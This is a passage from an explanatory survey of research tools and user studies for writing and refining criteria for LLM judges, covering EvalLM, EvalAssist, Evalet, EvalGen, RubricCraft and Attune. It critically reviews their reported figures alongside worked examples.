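Researchers wrote most of the judge prompts discussed so far and tested them on benchmarks with human labels. A developer with a new application usually has neither a benchmark nor labels, and may not yet know exactly what a good output looks like. Several research teams have built tools for this situation, and they all work in much the same way. The user describes a criterion in ordinary language, runs the judge on a few outputs, reads its verdicts and explanations, and edits the criterion. The user repeats this until the verdicts look right, then applies the criterion to a larger set of outputs.

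In an invented case, the shop from the earlier examples might go through the loop as follows to judge replies, again to the customer who wants to return her opened headphones.

| Run | Criterion (yes/no) | Verdict that looks wrong | Judge's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reply answers the customer's question. | "Yes" for a reply that offers an exchange but gives no deadline | The reply tells her that she can exchange them. |
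| 2 | The reply answers everything the customer asked. | "No" for a reply that gives the rule and the deadline | She also asked "Is anyone even there?" |
| 3 | The reply answers every question about the order or the returns policy. | None | – |

The explanations help because they show how the judge read the criterion. But after the first run, the shop could instead have required the reply to "state the 14-day deadline". That criterion would produce the right verdicts on these replies but wrong ones on most others, such as a reply about delivery costs. Users of one of the tools below made this kind of mistake.

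Reading outputs can change what people want from them, a pattern that *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. A tool therefore has to make criteria easy to change.

### EvalLM: comparing two prompts

For *EvalLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) first interviewed eight people who design prompts for new applications. All eight judged the outputs themselves. Because this took so long, they tried each new prompt on only one to three inputs, and four of them checked only their most important criteria.

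An EvalLM user enters a task, some sample inputs, two versions of a prompt for the task, and a list of criteria, each with a name and a description. The user can also choose from a built-in dictionary of criteria from earlier research. GPT-3.5 produces an output for each prompt and input. For each criterion, GPT-4, the judge, compares the two outputs in writing, picks out the relevant passages and scores each output from 1 to 10. The higher-scoring output wins.

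The screen shows the winner or a tie for each criterion, along with each prompt's share of wins. Clicking a criterion opens the explanation and highlights the passages. A question mark appears as a warning when the scores were close or repeated runs gave different results. The user can edit the prompts and criteria at any time, and record their own verdicts on some outputs to see how often GPT-4 matches them.

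For larger tests, the program also reports how often the judge gives the same verdict when it repeats an evaluation, and how often a second judge agrees with it. Disagreement between judges can reveal an unclear criterion. In Kim and colleagues' walkthrough, an imaginary developer sees that two judges often disagree about "Language Simplicity". She finds that GPT-4 is also assessing how complex the sentences are, so she changes the criterion to "Simple Vocabulary".

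EvalLM alternates the order of the outputs from one evaluation to the next instead of judging each pair in both orders. An individual verdict can therefore still depend on the order, and users can't tell from its explanation whether it does.

GPT-4 also reviews the criteria and suggests refining unclear ones, merging those that overlap and splitting those that are too broad. Participants in the user study accepted these suggestions, shortened here:

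| Suggestion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | Explainability: gives a detailed explanation of an angle on the news story | Clarity of Explanation: explains each angle clearly and in detail, so the user sees how it offers another perspective |
| Merge | Child-Friendly Language; Child-Friendly Understandability | Child-Friendly Communication: vocabulary and sentence structure suit a young child |
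| Split | Engagingness: engages a young child enough to understand the concept | Simplicity: simple language and concepts. Creativity: creative elements, such as analogies or stories |

GPT-4 is instructed not to add or remove information when it makes these suggestions, but the split adds analogies or stories. The original criterion doesn't require them, and an output could engage a child without them. The participant may have welcomed the addition. Still, model-written expansions lowered agreement with experts by about 20 points in Sharma and colleagues' study, so it matters that EvalLM users have to accept each change.

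Kim and colleagues tested the suggestions on 19 writing and role-play requests from MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| What GPT-4 judged | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 69.9% | 0.430 |
| Three general criteria | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| The same criteria after splitting and refining | 71.3% | 0.485 |

Two human voters reached a kappa of 0.496. The specific criteria did clearly better than the general ones but only 1.4 points better than a single question about overall quality, and with 19 requests that difference is weak evidence. The test also accepted every suggestion automatically, so it can't show whether users choose well among them.

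### What changed for EvalLM's users

Twelve people with experience writing prompts took part in the user study. Each spent 35 minutes on each of two tasks, improving a prompt that explains science to young children through an example and one that suggests new angles on a news story. They did one task with the full system and the other with a version without the judge or the suggestions, where they picked the winners by hand.

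| Measure | Source | With the judge | By hand | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different outputs evaluated | Software log | 20.4 | 10.1 | 0.03 |
| Prompts tried | Software log | 5.0 | 8.4 | 0.01 |
| Changes to criteria | Software log | 22.7 | 13.3 | 0.04 |
| Confidence in evaluating outputs | Own rating, 1–7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | <0.001 |
| Clarity of own criteria | Own rating, 1–7 | 6.4 | 4.9 | <0.01 |
| Satisfaction with the prompt | Own rating, 1–7 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.24 |
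| Mental demand | Own rating, 1–7 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 0.01 |

The abstract reports that participants needed 59% fewer revisions, but 5.0 is 59% of 8.4, so the reduction is 41%. Trying fewer prompts also isn't necessarily an advantage. Kim and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to better revisions, and several participants described the explanations as useful feedback. But participants had a fixed 35 minutes, so time spent reading verdicts and editing criteria also left less time for trying prompts.

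The number of outputs evaluated is also ambiguous. When participants used the judge, the number covers outputs that GPT-4 evaluated, and participants checked only some of those verdicts. Participants working by hand had to judge every output themselves, and they skipped some of their criteria on 47% of the samples.

Nobody besides the participants assessed the final prompts. Kim and colleagues decided against outside graders, who might value different qualities from the participants. That is a fair concern, but it means the study shows that people worked differently and felt more confident, not that their prompts were better or the verdicts more accurate. The suggestions clearly influenced the criteria, since participants used them to revise 79% of their final criteria.

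### EvalAssist: a choice between scores and comparisons

EvalAssist, a tool from IBM, separates judging from prompt writing, so users bring outputs they produced elsewhere. In their paper *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025) report more than 700 users at IBM.

The user first chooses between pointwise scoring, which the tool calls direct assessment, and pairwise comparison. In both modes, the user can define variables for background material, such as the source article for a set of summaries, and refer to them in the criterion. A criterion for direct assessment has a title, a description and any number of answer options, from a plain yes/no to a scale with a definition for each level. A pairwise criterion has no answer options and can be a single sentence. The user can also enter the expected result for each output, or the expected ranking.

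The judge first writes a free-form assessment, then chooses an option or a winner. A separate step condenses the assessment into the explanation shown on the screen. In pairwise mode, the judge compares every output with every other, which takes six comparisons for four outputs. The program then ranks the outputs by their share of wins. The results appear next to the user's expectations.

The program also runs each evaluation a second time with the options or outputs in a different order and marks the verdict in red if it changes. This extends the swap test to the levels of a scale. Some verdicts will be marked because of random variation rather than the change in order.

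Direct and pairwise modes can give a user very different impressions of the same output. In one example, the outputs were four summaries of an article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*. In direct mode, the judge failed a summary that the user had expected to pass. Its explanation called the summary inadequate, lacking in accuracy and clarity, and largely copied from the article's opening. In pairwise mode, the same summary beat the other three, and the explanations praised its accuracy and clarity. Both verdicts could be right, since a summary can be better than the other three and still be inadequate.

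Once the criterion seems to work, the user can download it in a Jupyter notebook, a document with runnable code that applies it to a larger dataset. IBM's *EvalAssist* page also advertises artificial edge cases for testing a criterion. Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues describe the generator that produces these cases in *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. The practitioners they consulted worried about circularity, in which models are judged by criteria that those models produced. Artificial cases can expose an ambiguous criterion, but a person still has to decide the right verdict.

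### How practitioners revised their criteria

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *EvalAssist*, studied 15 IBM employees who had evaluated models before. Each completed six tasks, using both modes for each of three types of text:

| Text | Quality to judge |
|---|---|
| Summaries of a news article | Which are preferable |
| Emails about an office Christmas party | Inclusiveness |
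| Answers from a personnel department's chatbot | Faithfulness to a reference document |

The participants wrote their own criteria and stopped when they were satisfied. The judges were four open models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral.

Participants ran 131 evaluations over the 90 tasks, averaging about 1.8 runs per task in direct mode and 1.1 in pairwise mode, a difference of 0.72. So they were usually satisfied with their first pairwise criterion. Ashktorab and colleagues think people felt more engaged in direct mode because it gave them more control. A simpler explanation is that a direct criterion has more parts to adjust. Pairwise explanations also appeared only after a click, and participants said they often missed them.

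In direct mode, the most common revision was to make the criterion more specific (37%), followed by switching to another judge model (18%). There were fewer than 40 reruns in this mode, so the percentages are rough. These are some of the edits from both modes, shortened:

| Type of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | The email mentions different cultures and holidays and is not exclusive to one. | The same, and it uses terms such as "holiday" and "festive". |
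| More general | The email includes people of every culture, background, gender and so on. | The email includes people of every culture and background. |
| Fewer levels | Absolutely / Somewhat / No | Yes / No |
| More levels | Yes / No | Excellent / Good / Average / Poor |
| Exclusion | The summary is accurate and concise. | The same, and it contains no invented data. |
| Instruction to the judge | Which summary best describes the article? | The same, but review each one without regard to the others. |

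Some of these edits are doubtful. Dropping gender shortens the sentence but also narrows the criterion, because an email that leaves out women could now pass. The last edit tells the judge to ignore the other summaries while choosing the best one, which defeats the purpose of a comparison. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that users write such instructions because they can't see the rest of the judge prompt, and recommend showing it to them.

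The paper also describes how one participant repeatedly revised a criterion for the chatbot's answers. The criterion required an answer to be factually correct according to the document, include information directly related to the question, and be clear and concise. The participant kept the wording of these requirements but changed the number of levels on the scale, rewrote the definitions of the levels, and tried different judge models.

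Changing the scale and the judge together is a natural way to look for a version that works, but if the verdicts improve, either change could be the reason. The criterion also still combined three qualities in one verdict, which makes it hard to tell which quality caused a disagreement.

### Different meanings and narrow criteria

Participants who judged the same emails for inclusiveness wrote conflicting criteria. Some required an email to mention many holidays, such as Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali. Others required it to mention no particular culture. One participant interpreted inclusiveness financially and checked that the gift exchange stayed within $40. One of the study's emails invites staff to a "Multicultural Holiday Celebration", names all four holidays and limits gifts to $20. It would pass the criteria on holidays and gift limits but fail the one against mentioning particular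 cultures.

EvalAssist helps one person express what they mean by a word such as "inclusive", but it doesn't settle whose definition the judge should use. A judge could apply that person's criterion perfectly and still disagree with most people at their company. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that everyone affected agree on such terms before anyone relies on the judge.

Many criteria also became too narrow. One required a summary to describe Vivien Leigh's dress and give the price and date, so no summary of another article could meet it. The study's design contributed to this, because each task used outputs from a single context and favored criteria that worked on those outputs. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that tools should show users outputs from varied contexts while they edit their criteria.

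### When users preferred each mode

Seven of the 15 participants preferred direct mode, four preferred pairwise mode and four said it depended on the task. Those who chose direct mode liked having more control and a separate verdict on each output. One pointed out that a ranking doesn't show whether any of the outputs are good. Those who preferred pairwise mode found it easier to write one sentence than a full scale, especially for something as abstract as the quality of a summary. One of those who said it depended on the task would use direct mode to check compliance and pairwise mode to find the best answer.

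Participants rated explanations 0.73 points more helpful in direct mode on a five-point scale, but the comparison is uneven because the pairwise explanations were hidden. Neither trust in the judge nor mental load differed significantly between the modes.

The paper concludes that people and the judge agreed more in direct mode, but it reports no such effect in its results. The only difference in agreement that came close to statistical significance was between task types (p = 0.08). The study therefore provides evidence about how people revise criteria and what they like, but no reason to expect more accurate verdicts from one mode than the other.

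### Evalet: tracing a score to passages

When a judge explains its score for a whole output, the user still has to find the passages that led to it. *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with EvalLM, aims to remove this step by having the judge rate individual passages.

The user uploads a set of inputs and outputs and describes each criterion. For every output, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picks out the fragments that matter for a criterion, gives each one a short label for its function, and rates that function as positive or negative. For example, an explanation of T cells for a young child describes them as "shooting their special microscopic guns". The model labels this fragment as personification under a criterion about engagement and as war-related imagery under one about age-appropriateness.

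Evalet's score is the share of functions rated positive, so an output with three positive functions and one negative gets 75%. A user who disagrees with the score can find the ratings responsible, whereas in EvalLM the judge chooses the score itself and the highlighted passages only accompany it. The reasons Evalet's model gives for each rating are still generated text and could be wrong.

The screen colours the fragments in each output and shows the label and the reason for each rating. A map groups similar functions from all the outputs, even if their wording differs, so "guns" and "giant armored tanks" appear close together. This makes inconsistent ratings easier to spot. In the paper's example, a developer reviews advertisements for creativity. The judge rates "Illuminate your next chapter" as positive because it uses a metaphor, but rates the metaphor in "Calm is just a drop away!" as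 negative because it isn't novel. The developer concludes that her criterion doesn't make clear how to judge wordplay.

To correct the judge, the user adds functions to a list of positive examples, negative examples or examples to ignore. These examples become part of the judge prompt in the next run, and the map shows whether similar functions now get the intended rating.

Kim and colleagues compared Evalet's method with a judge that gives each output a score from 1 to 5 and then picks out passages. Evalet's method found 90% of the sentences in which people had marked errors, while the other judge found 84%, and the two were about equally precise (61% and 62%). Evalet's method also chose the better of two chatbot replies more often (80.1% against 75.5%). Part of this second gain may come from its finer scores, since whole numbers from 1 to 5 produce more ties.

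Counting every function equally causes errors, since a reply with nine good points and one dangerous instruction would score 90%. The method can also lose the context of a passage. When a user asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the judge rated several harmless sentences in the answer as harmful.

### Finding errors and correcting them

Ten people who had worked with language models tested Evalet on 100 short horror stories and 100 social media advertisements. They used the fragment view for one type of output and, for the other, a version that gave each output an overall score and explanation and highlighted relevant passages. In each case, they had 15 minutes to list problems with the outputs and with the judge's verdicts, then 10 minutes to correct two problems with the judge that they were given.

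| Measure | Source | Fragments | Whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the judge's verdicts | Count | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Problems found in the outputs | Count | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in being able to fix problems | Own rating, 1–7 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Corrections that worked: advertisements | Test set | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Corrections that worked: horror stories | Test set | 24.9% | 37.7% |

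Participants found 48% more problems with the judge when they could see fragments (p = 0.04). The problems were verdicts that participants considered wrong or inconsistent, and no independent person checked them. The fragment view shows several verdicts per output instead of one, which gives people more to disagree with. Still, finding disagreements is the purpose of the tool, and participants said short passages were easier to check and compare. They found somewhat fewer problems in the outputs themselves, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

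Of the three user studies, only Kim and colleagues' tested whether users' edits improved verdicts on new outputs. They ran each participant's revised criterion on 20 outputs that contained the two given problems. Averaged over both tasks, the success rate was 51% when participants viewed fragments and 55% when they viewed whole outputs, but only five people used each combination of task and view. The study therefore gives no evidence that fragments help people correct a judge, although they do help people notice its errors.

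The likely reason is that participants using the fragment view could add only entire fragments as examples, some of them several sentences long, while in the other version they could select the exact phrase they meant. Kim and colleagues propose combining the two, using fragments to find a problem and free selection to correct it.

### When users believe a wrong explanation

All three tools rely on users to catch the judge's mistakes by reading its explanations, but a convincing explanation can lead a user to accept a bad verdict.

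The most direct evidence comes from the EvalAssist study, in which some participants changed their expected results partway through a task to match the judge's. They did this especially after reading the judge's explanations, which Ashktorab and colleagues say often convinced them. In conference slides on the study, also titled *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) present this as one way to improve alignment between people and the judge.

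Agreement between a user and a judge can rise even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. Suppose a user enters expected results for ten outputs and the judge matches seven of them. After reading the explanations, the user changes two of the other three to match the judge's verdicts, and agreement rises from 70% to 90%. The user may have been right to change them. One participant said that the judge had been more accurate than they were on their own criterion and had revealed gaps in a quick assessment. But the study didn't check which changes were corrections and which were mistakes, and both raise agreement equally.

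Participants in the EvalLM study rated their trust in the judge at 4.9 out of 7, and most checked at least some of its explanations. Kim and colleagues call this a healthy level of skepticism but also see a danger of over-reliance. Several participants said they might trust the judge more than themselves, either because they hadn't read the whole text or because they thought the model might know more.

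A separate check of 194 EvalLM explanations shows why errors can be hard to notice. Two annotators looked for five kinds of fault:

| Property of the explanation | Share without a fault |
|---|---|
| The passages it cites are relevant | 100% |
| It invents nothing about the outputs | 99.1% |
| It fits the score | 98.6% |
| Its reasoning is logical | 91.4% |
| It considers only the stated criterion | 84.2% |

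The most common error was judging something other than the criterion, often the amount of detail. The highlighted passages exist and support what the explanation says about them, so users have to compare the explanation with the criterion to notice this error.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people judge chatbots' answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to rely on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

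*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a more favourable result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test:

| Help from the AI | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and its explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone. They still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

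The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, whereas an explanation of a factual answer may depend on facts the reader doesn't know. If so, judge explanations should be safer for criteria such as "gives the deadline", which the user can check in the text, than for "creative" or "engaging". None of the three user studies tested this.

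The designers of all three tools try to make checking easier. EvalLM highlights passages, marks uncertain verdicts and lets the user read explanations from several runs. One participant increased the number of runs to see how the opinions differed. Comparing runs could reduce over-reliance by exposing inconsistencies, as in the chatbot study. But users may not look at what a tool shows them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people open the sources that AI search tools provide, even though providing them can reduce over-reliance.

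Evalet makes each check smaller by having users review fragments of an output instead of the whole. With whole outputs, one participant moved on whenever a score was 100% and the one-line summary seemed sensible, while another ignored the explanations out of distrust. With fragments, participants said they could tell more precisely when to trust the judge. One said they trusted it no more, but found it easier to verify. However, users can check only the fragments that the judge picked out. In the test on marked errors, the judge missed about one in ten of the relevant sentences, and Kim and colleagues suggest a second map for passages that it left out.

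EvalAssist marks verdicts that change with the order, which happened in 35% of the evaluations. Participants found the mark more helpful when it appeared, and one simplified a criterion because of it. But a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders, and then no mark appears. The expected results offer better protection if the user enters them before seeing any verdicts and the program keeps the original entries. The user could still change their mind, but the agreement figure would then show how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the user.

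## Tools that derive criteria from users' grades and corrections

EvalLM, EvalAssist and Evalet all need a criterion from the user before the judge can start, but many people can't supply a good one in advance. They recognise a bad output when they see it and only then work out what is wrong with it. Yet without a criterion, they can't grade outputs consistently. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of people who build products on language models, only three participants could explain with any clarity how they judge outputs by feel. One practitioner routinely noted what they liked and disliked about outputs and turned these reactions into written criteria.

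With the tools in this section, the user grades or corrects some outputs, and the program looks for criteria and checks consistent with those grades or corrections.

### EvalGen: choosing checks by the user's grades

EvalGen, the tool that Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built for *Who Validates the Validators?*, is for developers who run one prompt on many inputs and want automatic checks on the outputs. It works as follows:

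1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes yes/no criteria, such as a maximum length. The user edits, deletes and adds criteria, and decides whether a short program or an LLM judge should check each one.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, and EvalGen runs them all on the outputs.
3. In the meantime, the user reads outputs one at a time and gives each a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
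4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best fits the grades and shows the user how well it fits.

Users can also choose to grade at least five outputs before they see any criteria.

EvalGen measures the fit of a check, or a set of checks, by two rates:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{bad outputs that at least one check fails}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

$$\text{FFR} = \frac{\text{good outputs that at least one check fails}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

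FFR stands for false failure rate. The program combines the two into a score called alignment:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{FFR})}{\text{coverage} + (1 - \text{FFR})}$$

Alignment is a harmonic mean, so it is low when either of its parts is low. For example, a check that fails every output has a coverage of 1 but an alignment of 0.

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has graded ten of its chatbot's replies, six as good and four as bad. Two of the bad replies omit a deadline that the customer asked for, one promises a refund that the policy rules out, and one is rude. GPT-4 has written three candidates for the criterion "gives the deadline":

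| Candidate check | Bad replies failed | Good replies failed | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program looks for a number followed by "days" | 2 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A judge decides whether the reply gives the deadline, if the customer asked for it | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A judge decides whether the reply is complete and polite | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

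EvalGen would keep the check for completeness and politeness. Its extra coverage comes from the rude reply, which has nothing to do with deadlines. This can happen because a thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the reply broke. Three participants in the user study wanted to grade each criterion separately, partly because they found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind at once. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) instead learns criteria from comments that people attach to particular passages.

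False failures also add up across criteria. Suppose the shop adds a policy check that catches the promised refund but wrongly fails a different good reply. Each check now fails one of the six good replies, so together they catch all four bad replies but fail two good ones.

Users grade only a few outputs, so the choice of outputs matters. EvalGen gives each output a suspicion score by adding up the pass rates of the checks it failed, so failing a check that nearly every other output passes adds a lot to the score. It then alternates between showing the user high-scoring and low-scoring outputs. In a test with 16 grades, choosing outputs at random gave results that varied erratically between trials, while every method that used the suspicion score did better.

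### Comparison with a fully automatic system

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes criteria and checks without asking the user about the criteria. One task was to extract medical information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing personal details. The other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output.

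| Task | System | Checks | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Medical | SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Products | EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Products | SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

EvalGen used fewer checks than SPADE for both tasks and caught more bad product descriptions at the same rate of false failures. It also needed only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all the grades. However, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had graded every output, so they probably knew the common faults better than a new user would. The comparison therefore shows the value of well-informed criteria more than that of the selection method.

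The resulting checks were also weak. EvalGen's checks missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs and failed two in five good product descriptions. These rates imply a kappa with the human grades of about 0.26 on the medical task and 0.34 on the product task. GPT-4 wrote these checks, so newer models would probably write better ones.

### What happened when practitioners graded

Nine people who build software with language models used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Eight of the nine were pleased with the suggested criteria. But participants' ratings of how well the final checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

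The ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria while they graded. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

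Some disagreements became apparent only in particular outputs. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" and another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same check, a program that looks for "#", which matched only what the second participant meant. More grades would not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading.

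This is criteria drift. The study is good evidence that it happens, but weaker evidence of how common or lasting it is. The participants were new to the task, and somebody who had worked with these tweets for months might have had firmer criteria from the start. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time would not end the drift, because participants adapted their criteria to the model's output, and a new model or prompt would produce something else. They compare this to how courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Their argument is plausible, but a 40-minute session is too short to test it.

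### Criteria from experts, lay users and models

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recorded the criteria people wrote before and after seeing outputs, to find out what the outputs added. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received nutrition advice or tutoring. For each of three chatbot requests in their field, participants read the request and wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three answers and revised or added criteria. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two stages.

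For a request about breakfast cereal, the groups wrote criteria like these (shortened):

| Source | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Dietitian | Recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. |
| Lay user | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. |
| Model | Assess the added sugar in the cereal and its possible effects. |

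The dietitian's criterion adds knowledge that isn't in the request. A judge could apply it without any knowledge of nutrition, whereas the model's criterion leaves the judge to decide how much sugar is too much. Lay users cared more than the other groups about plain language and layout.

The next table shows the average number of nutrition criteria per person or model, summed across the study's finer categories. The "after" columns count only criteria that were new or revised after the answers appeared.

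| Subject of the criteria | Experts: before | Experts: after | Lay users: before | Lay users: after | Models: before | Models: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, reasons and layout | 0 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All subjects | 22.4 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 23.4 |

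A quarter of the criteria the dietitians wrote after reading some answers were about clarity or layout, which none of their earlier criteria mentioned. They had probably always wanted readable advice but had taken it for granted. They also wrote fewer criteria about follow-up questions, but this doesn't mean they had stopped caring about such questions, since their earlier criteria still applied.

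Experts and lay users added criteria for what was missing or wrong in the answers, while the models mostly described what the answers already contained. In one case, a model added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian added one against using the term "glycemic index". The models had only a brief instruction and are now old, so current models might write more specific criteria. Still, a team that let these models revise a rubric would have risked turning whatever the outputs happened to contain into requirements.

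### Learning or fitting?

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes in criteria are genuine drift or a form of overfitting, which is when a statistical model matches its training data too closely to work on other data. A person may learn from an output what they care about, or may only adjust their criteria to the outputs they have seen.

In the study, one dietitian had ruled out specific diets, such as ketogenic ones, before reading any answers. One answer then exposed a gap in her criteria by recommending other diets she considered harmful, so she added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. By contrast, a model wrote a criterion that names a supermarket's cinnamon cereal, so it can't apply to a question about any other food.

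Many changes to criteria are ambiguous. After reading an answer that opened with a clear verdict on the cereal, a dietitian added that answers should say right away whether a product is a good choice. She may have discovered a real preference, or she may have liked one well-written answer. Criteria from all three groups became more alike after the groups read the answers, but this fits either explanation because everyone read the same three answers.

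Everyone in the study had extra time as well as new information, so some of the later criteria might have come from further thought alone. A control group that spent the same 15 minutes revising without seeing any answers could help separate these effects. Another version of the study could give different groups different answers. If the groups' criteria still became more alike, the answers would be revealing shared standards. If each group's criteria followed its own answers, that would suggest people were fitting their criteria to the answers they saw. The most practical test is whether a revised criterion predicts the same person's grades on outputs they haven't yet seen, which requires held-out labels. Neither this study nor the EvalGen study tried it.

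*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test, although language models do the revising. Its system has several models attempt the same spreadsheet task and compares the attempts. It adds a criterion when two attempts differ in a way that no criterion covers, and rewrites a criterion when it fails work that seems correct. In an invented example, two attempts add a column of correct totals, but one uses formulas and the other pastes fixed numbers, which would go out of date after the next edit. A rubric that checks only the totals would give both the same score.

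On 259 tasks, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task alone. Little of this gain can come from studying attempts, because the system revised only 30 of the 259 rubrics after doing so. RubricCraft also had a more elaborate prompt than the simpler method and, unlike it, was given the changes that the reference solution made to the spreadsheet.

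In a separate run, RubricCraft revised 20 rubrics that it had accepted after seeing a single attempt, this time using attempts from three different models. AI reviewers audited 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. In some harmful cases, all three models had made the same mistake and the revised rubric allowed it. Varied outputs can reveal missing criteria, but not a fault that all the outputs share. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the revised rubrics on the same outputs that had prompted the revisions, so even the improvements may not carry over to new outputs.

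Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them outputs, and again afterwards if there is money for it. In their study, experts gave criteria about professional standards before seeing outputs and about readability afterwards, which supports doing both. They didn't test whether an LLM judge agrees more with people when given these criteria.

### Attune: scores from comparisons

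EvalGen starts from a prompt to develop its criteria, and it checks one output at a time. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a tool for scoring any set of texts, such as job applications or student essays. Attune starts by comparing the texts with one another.

The main example comes from a simulated disaster in which a judge, GPT-4.1, scores patients' injuries from 1 to 4, with 4 as the most severe:

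| Patient | Judge | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of six, trapped under a bus seat, unresponsive, no breathing or pulse | 4 | 4 |
| Child with a pulse who makes eye contact, breathes 36 times a minute, bleeds from the ears and has a bruised neck | 4 | 2 |

The judge gave both children the same score, although one shows no signs of life and the other is responsive. Chopra and colleagues attribute this to scoring each patient in isolation. An unclear scale could also explain it. The dataset's own rubric defines 4 as unlikely to survive and 3 as needing care within an hour. A judge whose prompt describes 4 only as "most severe" could reasonably give it to a child who is bleeding from the ears.

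Before building Attune, the researchers watched 12 people experienced with LLM judges try to improve scores through a chat window. Each request made the program rewrite the judge prompt and score everything again. One participant wanted to change a few scores but saw all of them recalculated. Another got a different spread of scores from the same prompt. A third wanted to cap the score of essays under 5,000 characters at 5, but the program couldn't enforce a fixed rule. Participants without reference scores found it hard to tell whether they were making progress.

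Attune therefore separates the judge's opinions from the calculation of scores. The judge compares pairs of items, names a winner or a tie, and gives reasons. A language model merges the reasons into a list of criteria, such as "unresponsive" or "capillary refill", and the judge then records a value for each criterion and item. The program doesn't use these values to set the scores. It looks for whole-number scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible, by minimising

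$$\sum_j w_j v_j$$

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the scores contradict comparison *j* and 0 otherwise. The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a win and 2 for a tie. Suppose the judge finds patient X worse off than Y, Y worse off than Z, and X and Z equal. No set of scores can satisfy all three verdicts:

| Scores for X, Y, Z | Contradicted verdicts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | X and Z are equal | 2 |
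| 2, 2, 2 | X is worse than Y; Y is worse than Z | 2 |
| 2, 1, 2 | Y is worse than Z | 1 |
| 4, 1, 4 | Y is worse than Z | 1 |

The last two rows are equally good, although one puts X and Z at 2 and the other puts them at 4. Comparisons can rank patients, but the user has to specify how badly injured a patient must be to get a 4.

Finally, Attune describes each group of scores with rules, such as "slow capillary refill and altered mental state". It looks for conditions that are more common inside the group than outside it and combines them until every item in the group matches at least one rule. The rules therefore fit the current items by design, and Chopra and colleagues leave testing them on new items to future work.

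### Corrections as constraints

A user who disagrees with Attune can change the calculation instead of rewording a prompt:

| Correction | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|
| Drag an item to another score | The item must have that score |
| Give a range for an item | Its score must stay within the range |
| Edit a rule | Every item that matches the rule must have the stated score |
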